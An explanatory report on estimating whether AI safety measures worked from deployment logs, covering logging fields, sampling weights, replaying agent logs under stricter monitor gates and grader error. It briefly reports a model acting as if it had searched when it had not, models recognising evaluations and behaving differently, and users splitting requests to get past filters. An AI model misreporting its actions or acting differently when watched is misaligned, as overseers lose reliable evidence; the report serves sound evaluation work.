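# Deployment records for judging AI safety measures after the fact

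## What does it take to know whether a safety measure worked?

Companies that offer chatbots and other AI systems to the public often change them to prevent harm. A company may put a filter between the model and the user, retrain the model, close a feature to children or forbid certain uses. Such a change is a safety measure, also called a "mitigation" or "safeguard". Most of the evidence about what a measure achieved is in the deployment record, which is everything the company keeps about the system in use: logs of what people typed and what the system answered, the history of changes, and reports of harm.

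There are few good estimates of such effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world, and cited the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as one reason. There is much more evidence on how models and filters perform in tests before release, but those tests don't measure effects after release.

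### Testing before release

A tester can check a filter by writing a few hundred dangerous requests and counting how many get through. This shows what the filter can and cannot catch, but not how often real users make such requests, how they word them, or what they do after a refusal. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* similarly says that, for AI in public services, testing a system against technical benchmarks helps to show that it is safe, but finding out whether introducing it changed anything requires a separate study with broader evidence.

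In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) counted several kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations with successive GPT-5 models, then checked whether tests had predicted the changes from one model to the next. One set of tests used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

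The researchers' own method did much better, at 92% on the same comparisons. They took conversations from the previous model's deployment, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The method's predicted rates could still be far off. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one.

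One reason for the gap is that a model can recognise a test and may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, against 5.4% of real conversations. Filters can also fail because their developers trained them on the wrong data. The review *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) cites a classifier for sexual risk that was trained on conversations involving adult decoys and performed poorly on real conversations. Finally, testers cannot test for what they have not thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies new kinds of attack and unforeseen uses as sources of failures that no assessment before release would catch.

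Running old conversations through a new model comes close to the comparison needed to judge a safety measure after the fact, because the users' messages stay the same and only the model changes. One could test a filter the same way. But the simulation stops after a single reply, so it doesn't show whether users would then reword the request, give up, or open a different app.

### A filter and a falling number

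Suppose some people use a chatbot to write scam messages. On 1 June the company switches on a filter that blocks replies resembling scam messages. In May, 40 of every 100,000 replies that reached users were flagged as scam messages; in June, 20 were. Did the filter halve the problem?

The outcome is the quantity that the measure is supposed to change, here the rate of flagged replies. A grader, which can be a classifier, a model or a person, decides whether a logged reply counts as harmful. The rate's denominator is the exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Here that is the number of replies, though for other measures it might be users or, with self-driving cars, miles. Exposure also affects whether the fall in the rate could be due to chance. With ten million replies a month, the number flagged drops from 4,000 to 2,000, which is far too much for chance to explain.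 With ten thousand replies, the same proportional fall is a drop from four to two, which chance could explain.

What nobody can look up is the counterfactual: the rate that June would have had without the filter. The effect of the filter is the difference between the two Junes:

effect = observed rate − counterfactual rate

If the rate would have stayed at May's 40 flagged replies per 100,000 without the filter, the filter lowered it by 20. If the rate would have dropped to 25 anyway, the filter lowered it by only 5, and if it would have dropped to 15, the filter raised it by 5. Comparing only May with June means assuming the first case without checking it. The British government guidance *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* distinguishes whether an outcome changed from whether the policy caused the change. For the second question, it ranks before-and-after designs with no comparison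 group lowest, except in the rare case where the policy is the only plausible cause.

For the filter, there are at least five other plausible causes, and each calls for a different record.

| What else could explain the fall | How it would work | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More benign users | People with no interest in scams join, and flagged replies become a smaller share of the total | Number of replies and flagged replies by type of use and age of account, before and after |
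| A changed grader | The new version misses scam texts that the old one caught | Version history of the grader, and stored replies from both months for a single grader to score again |
| A new model in the same week | The new model refuses scam requests by itself | A change log (a dated list of every alteration), with the model version and the filter's action attached to each reply |
| Users moving to another app | Scammers meet the filter, leave and carry on elsewhere | Activity of blocked accounts after the block, and data from other products |
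| An existing downward trend | The rate was falling before June for other reasons | Rates for many weeks or months before the filter, measured in the same way |

To illustrate the first row, suppose one million of May's ten million replies went to accounts with a high scam rate, 310 per 100,000, and the other nine million went to ordinary accounts with a rate of 10. That makes 3,100 plus 900 flagged replies, or 40 per 100,000. Now suppose ordinary use grows until the chatbot gives 30 million replies a month, and nobody changes their behaviour. There are then 3,100 plus 2,900 flagged replies, or 20 per 100,000. The rate has halved with no help from the filter, while the number of scam texts reaching users has risen by half.

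An existing trend can also make a measure look effective. If the rate was 80 in March, 60 in April and 40 in May, continuing that trend would give 20 in June even without the measure. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) describe a hypothetical system whose outcomes look better after its launch, but are worse than the earlier trend would have produced, so the launch did harm. They ask anyone who reports a before-and-after result to show at least the earlier trend and any change in who the users were.

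The new model and the changed grader are co-occurring changes, events near the date of a safety measure that could themselves explain the result. Such changes cause problems in real records. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than it changed between one model and the next. They could not clearly determine why, because OpenAI had also been updating the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation) and making other adjustments. Someone who compared only two months from such a series could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a filter. The team did guard against one alternative explanation, a change in the grader, by freezing its graders before release and running the same ones on the real conversations afterwards.

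Statistical designs can deal with some of the others. An interrupted time series projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what followed, and a difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that the measure did not affect. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central manual on evaluation, treats adding a difference-in-differences as a way to strengthen an interrupted time series, since a comparison group reduces the need to assume that the old trend would have continued. An analyst can use these designs only if the records include the data they require, such as dates, figures for earlier months or a comparison group.

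Users moving to another app create a different problem, called displacement, in which the harm moves to another product, account or provider instead of disappearing. Here the filter did lower the chatbot's rate, and the company's estimate could be correct for its own product, but the public would still learn almost nothing from it about the total number of scams.

### What the model says, what users do, what harm follows

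Displacement complicates the judgment because a flagged reply is only the first step towards harm. The outcome of a safety measure can be measured at three levels. The first is what the model says, which a company can read from its own logs. The second is what users do next, such as rewording the request, giving up, or sending the message to ten thousand people. The third is the harm itself, in this case the money that victims lose.

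A fall at the lowest level may not produce a fall at the higher levels. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A scammer might ask for a polite letter from a bank, then for a more urgent tone, then for a line about a frozen account, and get the same text as before. A grader that reads one reply at a time may flag none of the three replies, in which case the logged rate drops even though the scammer's behaviour has hardly changed.

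A change in users' behaviour also does not show whether harm fell. The filter may have deterred a thousand amateurs but missed the five accounts behind most of the losses. Losses may also fall because banks tightened their checks in June, even if the filter contributed nothing. Flat losses would not prove that the filter failed either. If chatbots help with only a small share of all scams, even an excellent filter on one of them would have no visible effect on national fraud figures. Little is known about that share, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is as limited.

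Wilder and Zhou see the same problem in projects that use machine learning for social good. Researchers often measure what a digital platform already records, such as whether people engage with health messages, because tracing the effect on health is harder. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to state what evidence connects the convenient measure to people's welfare and, where the connection is weak, to consider paying for better data. For the scam filter, that would mean following a sample of blocked users, or asking banks about losses, before announcing that the filter protects the public.

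Some of that data lies outside any single company. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, proposes tracing material in circulation back to the model that produced it, as a rough measure of how well that model's safeguards work. Because this measure starts from the harm, it can catch what a company's own grader missed. It also requires measurement across platforms, and the paper notes that companies may have little incentive to give the access such studies need.

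### An early case for joining the records

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) is an early proposal to connect these levels deliberately. It divides information about AI in use into three types. Integration information covers which businesses and sectors build on which models, usage information covers what people do with the resulting applications, and the third type covers incidents and wider effects on society. Different parties hold different types. The firm that hosts a model may know how much traffic it gets, the firm behind an application knows more about what its customers want, and outside observers discover most incidents.

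Stein and colleagues call monitoring "interconnected" when it links different kinds of information to each other and links that information to specific safety measures. In the scam case, the first link would connect a victim's report to the conversation that produced the text. The second would connect that conversation to the filter, so that an engineer could see whether the filter was on, whether it fired and what to change.

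Their evidence that such links are useful comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-level monitoring of drugs with the observations of individual doctors, and can respond by adding a warning label or taking a drug off the market. Incident reporting in hospitals works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. The authors judge that monitoring in other industries has been at least partly effective, though not everywhere. Accident investigation, for example, sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

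Stein and colleagues also list data that governments could request from AI companies. Misuse statistics, such as the number of requests a system declined and the number of accounts a company closed, are the closest to the scam filter. The researchers suggest using these statistics to gauge how well safeguards work, but warn that a company that must publish them gains a reason to detect less misuse, and that the numbers may help attackers.

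If declined requests double in June, the filter may be catching more of the same attempts, or scammers may be trying twice as often, and the published count would be the same in both cases. To tell these apart, an analyst needs data on the attempts that succeeded as well as those that failed, and some idea of how many attempts there would have been in June anyway. Stein and colleagues expect that analysts could infer causes by combining such data with surveys and economic indicators, but they do not set out a design for doing so. Linked records can show that a particular scam text got past the filter, but working out how many scams the filter prevented requires comparing June with what would have happened without it.

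## What must a log contain for the effect of a change to be recoverable?

An analyst estimating the filter's effect needs fewer facts about each conversation than an engineer tracing one scam text, who needs the full record of one conversation. But the analyst needs those facts for all kinds of conversations, including the millions in which nothing went wrong.

Most published advice on logging is meant to help investigators explain incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers should keep so that investigators can work out why an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser) caused harm. The list includes timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location, the model's inputs and outputs, and the outputs of filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends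 that developers of agents also record outcomes and reasoning traces, such as the plans an agent rejected. An analyst measuring the effect of a change can use all of this too. But the list from Ezell and colleagues leaves out which test group a user belonged to and what share of similar records the company kept, two facts that matter only in a comparison.

### The fields of one record

Here is a possible record of a single reply from the chatbot with the scam filter.

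| Field | Example | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 June, 14:02 | Sorting replies into before and after, or seeing an earlier trend |
| Model and prompt version | Model 5.2, system prompt 41 | Separating the filter's effect from that of a new model or prompt |
| Safeguard version and threshold | Filter 3, blocks at 0.90 | Telling a stricter filter from a rise in scam attempts |
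| Region and user tier | Brazil, free account | Seeing for whom the filter worked, or using people who did not get it as a comparison |
| Test group | Filter on | Comparing randomly chosen users with and without the filter |
| Safeguard's score | 0.72 | Working out what a different threshold would have done |
| Action taken | Allowed | Checking whether the filter did what its score called for |
| What happened next | User asked for a shorter version | Finding out whether people gave up, tried again or carried on |
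| Time of any harm | Victim paid on 5 June | Telling harm that the filter could have prevented from harm already done |

A log must record the score and the threshold as well as the action. Suppose the filter gives every reply a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above 0.90. In June it blocks 2,000 replies. In July the company lowers the threshold to 0.80, and the filter blocks 3,000. If the log records only "blocked" or "allowed", an analyst cannot tell whether scammers became more active or the filter became stricter. With the scores, the analyst can count the July replies above 0.90. If there are still 2,000, the other 1,000 blocks come from the lower threshold.

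Scores are also useful for replies that nobody blocked. A company can run a new filter for a month without letting it act, and later count how many replies it would have stopped. Analysts also need these scores to compare replies just below the threshold with replies just above it.

The action needs its own field because the score does not always determine it. For example, the filter may be down for an hour, or a customer may be exempt. A Microsoft logging module records the two separately. In its documentation's example, a guardrail gives a text a risk score of 0.95 for hate speech, and a separate entry records the decision to block it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends logging the risk score, the rule that applied, the outcome and whether anyone approved the action.

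Standard logging tools do not necessarily include these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, lists the fields for a call to an AI model in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The list has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered, which helps when the two differ. But the system prompt is optional, and there is no field for a safeguard's score, its threshold or a test group. A company that wants to evaluate a filter has to add the missing fields itself.

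The log should record every user's test group, including users the filter never blocked. Otherwise an analyst may compare blocked users with everyone else, which mostly means comparing scammers with non-scammers.

Region and user tier matter because an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose half of all replies are in English and half in Portuguese, and the rate of flagged replies falls from 40 to 20 in English but stays at 40 in Portuguese. An analyst who saw only the overall rate fall to 30 could conclude that the filter helped modestly everywhere, when it did nothing for the Portuguese replies. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reviewed 28 cases of AI in use and found several in which averages concealed failures for particular groups. They argue that evaluators should follow what happens to users over time and report it group by group. Following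 users over time requires an identifier that links each user's conversations, but not the user's name.

### Why there must also be a change log

A company needs a change log as well as version numbers, because version numbers show that something changed but not what. Some changes, such as a new rule about who may use a feature, may also leave no trace in the individual records.

The history of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026 shows what an analyst would face without one. Users had complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

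- From 4 March to 7 April, the agent by default spent less effort on reasoning before it answered.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse.

The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find its cause.

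None of these was a safety measure, but they could have ruined the evaluation of one. Suppose Anthropic had switched on a safety filter in Claude Code on 8 April. Two of the problems were present in the week before, and only the last days of one fell in the week after. Comparing the two weeks would have mixed the effect of the filter with the effect of the repairs. An analyst who knew the dates and the affected users could have limited the comparison to sessions that neither problem affected, in which the user had chosen the level of effort and never paused for an hour.

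Each entry in a change log needs a start date, an end date if there is one, a description, and the models, products and users concerned. Ezell and colleagues recommend change logs for each new model version, covering its training and any changes to the surrounding software. A log with one entry per model would have been too coarse for Claude Code, because the first two changes came without a new model.

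### Silent updates behind a fixed name

Many companies build products on a model that another firm runs, and depend on that firm to tell them about changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not disclose. The change may be to the model itself, a filter, the system prompt, or the rules for choosing which model answers. Eight of the providers published release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

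If a provider changes a model but keeps its name, a log that identifies the model only by name won't show the change, even if it was public. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer with such a log would have to compare the date of each reply with DeepSeek's release notes to find out which model had written it.

If a silent update happens close to the date of a safety measure, the analyst does not know that two things changed at once. An earlier silent update can cause an abrupt shift in the trend that the analyst wants to project forward. Silent updates also make the simplest check, resending stored prompts to the old model, unreliable because a different system may now answer under the old name.

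Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how much a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Only one of the original models was still available under its old identifier. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. If an investment fund had introduced a measure against this bias between the two tests, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the measure look responsible for a fall that happened without it. Facchini wants providers to attach a version record to every response.

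Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), states that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. The researchers still treated the date of each response as part of what they were measuring and tested for drift. That is sensible, since Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the system answering them is the one described in its safety evaluation. Providers can make at least the deployed files verifiable. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents that changes whenever they do.

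Without such proof, a version name and a date mainly help to rule comparisons out, because matching names do not prove that the behaviour was the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that names and dates help to show when one should definitely not assume the same behaviour.

### When the log keeps only a sample

A company that does not want to store everything may keep every flagged reply and a random 1% of the rest. In the earlier example, the grader flagged 4,000 of May's ten million replies, so the log would contain those 4,000 and 99,960 others. Someone who treats it as a complete record would get a rate of 3,848 flagged replies per 100,000, almost a hundred times the true rate of 40.

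To correct this, the analyst gives every record a weight:

weight = 1 / probability that the company kept the record

Counting each flagged reply once and each unflagged reply 100 times gives 4,000 + 99,960 × 100 = 10,000,000 replies, and the rate is again 40 per 100,000.

A change in the sampling rate is more dangerous than an error by a factor of a hundred, which is easy to notice. Suppose the company raises the share of unflagged replies it keeps to 2% on 1 June, the day it switches on the filter, and suppose the filter does nothing. June's log contains 4,000 flagged replies and 199,920 others, so the unweighted rate of flagged replies is 1,962 per 100,000, which is about half of May's. If nobody recorded the sampling rates, the analyst cannot tell from these records that the change in sampling caused the entire drop.

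Missing weights can also hide harm that a grader overlooked. Suppose a better grader later rescores the May log and finds 30 scam texts among the unflagged replies. Without weights, the old grader seems to have caught 4,000 scams and missed 30, a failure rate below 1%. When the weights are included, the estimate rises to about 3,000 missed scams, or more than 40% of the total. This estimate is much closer to the truth but imprecise. Each of the 30 texts stands for a hundred, so chance could move the estimate by about 1,100 in either direction.

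Each record should include its sampling probability, because a safety measure can change which records the company keeps. Suppose the company logs every flagged reply and 1% of the others. If it lowers the threshold for flagging from 0.90 to 0.80, the chance of logging a reply with a score of 0.85 rises from 1% to 100%. The number of such replies in the log rises a hundredfold even if nobody's behaviour has changed. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* already defines a field for this purpose, a sampling threshold that accompanies the record. An analyst can use it to calculate the record's weight, which the standard calls the "adjusted count". For example, a record kept with a probability of 25% counts as four.

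If the sampling rate is missing, a separate total can sometimes replace it. For example, billing data might show that there were 9,996,000 unflagged replies in May, so the 99,960 in the log are 1% of them. But 1% is only an average. If the company kept a smaller share of replies at busy times, weighting every logged unflagged reply by 100 would undercount whatever people do at those times. If the company kept no unflagged replies, weighting can't recover them.

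### Replaying a log under a different rule

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for when a log contains enough to recover the effect of a change. The paper aims to predict the effect before a company makes the change, but an evaluation afterwards also requires estimating what would have happened under the other rule.

In Zhao and colleagues' setting, an agent works through a task step by step. A second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each proposed action, and a gate allows or blocks it. The existing gate allows every action. To assess a stricter gate, the analyst follows each logged run, which they call an episode, to the first step where the new gate would have acted differently.

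Their toy episode has four steps, with made-up risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that ends the episode at any score above 0.94 would allow the first two steps and stop before the third. It would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second. A log that records only whether harm occurred looks the same in both cases. Collecting more episodes does not help, because the log still does not show in how many of them the gate would have prevented the harm. If every logged episode involved harm, the harm rate under the new gate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

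The general calculation divides all episodes into three groups and adds up their harm, each as a share of the total:

harm rate under the new rule = harm in episodes where the new rule changes nothing + harm before the stop in episodes that it ends + harm in episodes that it changes but does not end

For the second group, no logged episode contains a stop, so the company has to state what outcome a stop counts as. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task with no further harm.

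A log determines the first two terms if any two episodes that look identical in it contribute the same amount to the result. The log in the toy example fails this test if it omits the timing of harm, because harm at the second step contributes 1 and harm at the fourth contributes 0, yet their records match. A log must pass this test for the terms to be recoverable. Suppose two episodes look alike but contribute different amounts, and that only the first ever happens in one world and only the second in another. Both worlds then produce the same log, but the correct results differ.

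The condition also shows that a company can leave out a field when the other fields determine it. In one of the experiments, agents changed bookings in a simulated airline database. Rerunning an automatic harm checker on the stored actions recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 episodes.

If a log does not record harm at each step, it can be impossible to rule out much higher harm rates. In 300 episodes of agents working at a computer's command line, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm ceiling for a stopping gate, the highest harm rate that the data could not rule out with 95% confidence. With a record of harm at each step, they had to count 12 episodes as harmful, and the ceiling was 6.4%. Without it, they had to count 37, and the ceiling rose 2.5-fold to 15.9%. The relative rise was smaller with a stronger agent (1.4-fold, from 25.3% to 35.3%) and slight in the airline setting (from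 48.7% to 51.1%).

The third term is harder because it concerns gates that refuse an action and let the agent continue. The original log contains no refusals, so it cannot show what an agent does after one. Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates with a log of 7,200 episodes. They would approve a gate if it kept harm to at most 25% and the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks. From the log alone, harm could be from 24.4% to 34.5% under one gate and from 10.0% to 45.1% under the other. The lower figures assume that the agent does nothing more after a refusal, and the higher figures assume that it does harm whenever it gets another step. Both ranges include 25%, so the log was not enough to decide whether to approve either gate.

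To fill the gap, the researchers had saved copies of the agent's working environment along the way. They restarted each affected episode at the point of the first refusal and ran only the remainder. For the gate with the wider range, the count was as follows:

- 387 harmful episodes among the 4,271 in which the gate never acted;
- 23 among the 92 in which it first acted at the very last step, when the agent could do nothing more;
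- 730 among the remaining 2,837.

That makes 1,140 of 7,200, or 15.8%, compared with 16.5% when they ran the gate live. For the other gate, the figures were 27.9% in the rerun and 28.8% live. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests, which were to approve one gate and reject the other.

The method assumes that nothing else changes. A silent update would violate this, and replay is of little use for judging a retrained model. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of the episodes. The method also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the change. When the researchers mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the gate ended 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when they did not.

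All of these experiments ran in sandboxes, isolated test environments without real users, and harm meant breaking a written rule, such as a ban on network access. The second assumption is much less safe for a public chatbot, because people who hear about a new filter may change their requests before it blocks them.

Evaluators often also have to use a log recorded with a safety measure on to estimate what would have happened without it, which is harder than the reverse. June's log comes from a chatbot with the filter on, so it does not show how the blocked conversations would have gone without it. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to log under the most permissive gate that is safe and to assess stricter ones from that log. For the scam filter, that makes the May log the better starting point, as long as the company stored the filter's scores or the texts needed to calculate them. But even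 the May log cannot show what users would have done after a block, since they can always write another message. The company cannot restart a person from a saved state, as Zhao and colleagues could with an agent, so it has to observe some people with the filter and some without it.

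## How can harm be measured the same way before and after a change?

Any comparison between groups of people or months relies on a grader to decide which replies were harmful, and graders make mistakes. When harm is rare, even a very accurate grader's mistakes can hide most of a real improvement, and changing the grader can make harm appear to fall when it hasn't.

### What a grader's mistakes do to a rare event

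Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Both affect the rate in the log:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the harmful replies that the grader caught, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 99.9%, and a safety measure halves the true rate from 0.10% to 0.05%. For every 100,000 replies, the count is roughly this:

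| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that the grader flags | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless replies that the grader flags | 100 | 100 |
| All flagged replies | 180 | 140 |
| Apparent rate | 0.18% | 0.14% |

The number of harmful replies halves, but the measured count falls by only 22% because it includes false alarms. These come from harmless replies, which are about as numerous after the change as before, so they add about the same amount to both counts. Missed harmful replies don't cause the discrepancy, since without false alarms the count would have fallen from 80 to 40, which is still a halving.

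An analyst who knows the grader's accuracy can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.18% − 0.10%) / 0.799, or 0.10%, for the first period, and 0.05% for the second. But the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. If the analyst assumed 99.95%, the rates would be 0.16% and 0.11%, a fall of only 31%. At 99.85%, the second period's rate would be below zero. To measure specificity, someone has to read harmless replies and count how many the grader flags. Even 10,000 replies are too few in this case, because the grader would flag about ten of them, and chance could easily make that four or sixteen, which correspond to specificities of 99.96% and 99.84%.

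Checking only flagged replies takes less work. Reviewers would find that about 44% of them were harmful before the change (80 of 180) and 29% afterwards (40 of 140). Multiplying each share by the number of flagged replies recovers the 80 and the 40, and therefore the halving. A few hundred reviews per period would give a usable estimate. The shortcut assumes that the grader catches the same share of harmful replies in both periods, and it gives no information about the harmful replies the grader missed.

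### One grader for old and new traffic

Now suppose the true rate stays at 0.10%, but the company replaces its grader with a better one whose specificity is 99.95%. False alarms drop from 100 to 50 per 100,000 replies, so the flagged total drops from 180 to 130. That 28% drop is larger than the one seen when the true rate halved.

To measure harm the same way before and after a change, the company can keep a random sample of raw conversations from before the change and have a single grader score both periods. Keeping only a table of old flags is not enough, because the new grader needs the text. Williams and colleagues did something similar with test results for GPT-5. OpenAI had changed its graders since it first published the scores, so the researchers recomputed them before comparing GPT-5 with later models.

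Even a single grader can be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, gives some examples. GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful content, 0.868 against 0.943. OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. In another category, invented facts, the company suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other.

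The same document shows that a monitor's sensitivity can depend on how severe the failure is. OpenAI tested a monitor for misbehaving coding agents on transcripts that people had already labelled. It caught 97.6% of the clearly severe cases but only 69% of the borderline ones. If a safety measure turned every clear case into a borderline one, such a monitor would flag 29% fewer cases even though none had disappeared. People therefore need to check a sample of replies from both periods, including some that the grader did not flag, preferably without knowing which period each came from.

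### The October 2025 update to ChatGPT

The best-known public claim about a safety measure's effect in live chatbot traffic concerns people in mental distress. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had retrained with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, estimated how much less often the new model gave replies that fell short of the company's written standards, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

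| Area | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | Share of weekly users showing signs | Share of messages showing signs | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

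These small shares still represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people.

The figures in the second column are what an evaluator would want, because they describe real conversations, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. Suppose the old model gave undesired replies to half of the messages showing emotional reliance. With 30 such messages per 100,000, that makes 15 undesired replies, and an 80% fall prevents 12 of them. If the old model fell short in only a tenth of its replies, the same fall prevents 2.4. Leaving out the rates also makes the figures easy to misread. Heise online's news report *ChatGPT* took the fall of 65% to 80% to mean that "more than 20 percent" of the replies still missed OpenAI's standard. The remaining share could be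 far smaller, because an 80% fall leaves 20% of the old failure rate, not 20% of all replies.

The post also omits sample sizes and margins of error for live traffic, the dates of the periods compared, the graders' accuracy, and whether the same grader scored both periods. These omissions matter a great deal because the events are so rare. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 10 of every 100,000 messages, so a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce about as many false alarms as real cases. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

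Such errors could make the reported 65% fall too high or too low, and it is hard to tell which. If the number of false alarms stayed constant, the real fall would be larger than the reported one, as in the worked example. But OpenAI used the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model and to track its performance. A model trained this way may learn to produce the phrases that a grader looks for, such as a suggestion to call a crisis line, without responding better in other ways, in which case the real fall would be smaller than reported.

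Around the time it retrained the model, OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It reports observing the fall for self-harm while rolling out both the new model and additional safeguards, so that figure doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. Rerouting also changes which conversations each model receives, so a model's failure rate can change even if its behavior doesn't.

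OpenAI also compared the two versions on the same difficult test conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of unacceptable replies in the mental health test fell from 73% with the August model to 7% with the October model. Because the conversations were the same, a change in users cannot explain the drop. The model very probably improved, but the size of the improvement in ordinary use is much less certain, and the published figures do not show whether anyone was harmed less.

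### What clinicians can and cannot settle

In the last column of the table, clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the live figures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also judged conversations that OpenAI had chosen for being difficult. The estimates of 39% from one comparison and 65% from the other therefore do not contradict each other, but neither can be used to check the other.

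Clinicians are well suited to judge whether a grader is right, but in OpenAI's review they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If half of the replies were undesirable and two clinicians guessed at random, they would agree half the time, so 74% agreement would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If only a fifth of the replies were undesirable and each clinician marked a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only slightly better than chance.

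*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined whether expert ratings can serve as a correct answer. Three psychiatrists with similar training independently rated chatbot replies, using a shared scoring guide that they had practised with. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article by Stanford HAI, part of the university where most of the researchers work, says that experts rarely agree on what is safe. Experts may agree more on narrower questions, such as whether a reply mentioned a crisis line, but a model can pass many narrow checks and still handle a conversation badly.

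Disagreement between raters makes the true failure rate hard to establish, but it distorts a comparison less if the same people rate both versions. Suppose a strict clinician objects to 30 of 100 old replies and 15 of 100 new ones, while a lenient colleague objects to 16 and 8. Both find that failures halved. But if the strict clinician rated only the old replies and the lenient one only the new, failures would appear to fall from 30 to 8, or by 73%. If they swapped roles, failures would appear to fall only from 16 to 15.

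### The same update, measured again a month later

OpenAI cautioned that its tools were still evolving and that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones." The company's own documents bear this out. In November 2025, when it released the next models, it published new scores for the August and October versions in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). These are the shares of replies that failed four of the tests, first as OpenAI published them in October and then as it published them in November:

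| Test | October scores: August model → October model | Fall | November scores: August model → October model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% → 2.4% | 95% | 31.2% → 1.4% | 96% |
| Mental health | 72.7% → 7.4% | 90% | 74.9% → 5.6% | 93% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% → 11.0% | 44% | 14.2% → 5.7% | 60% |
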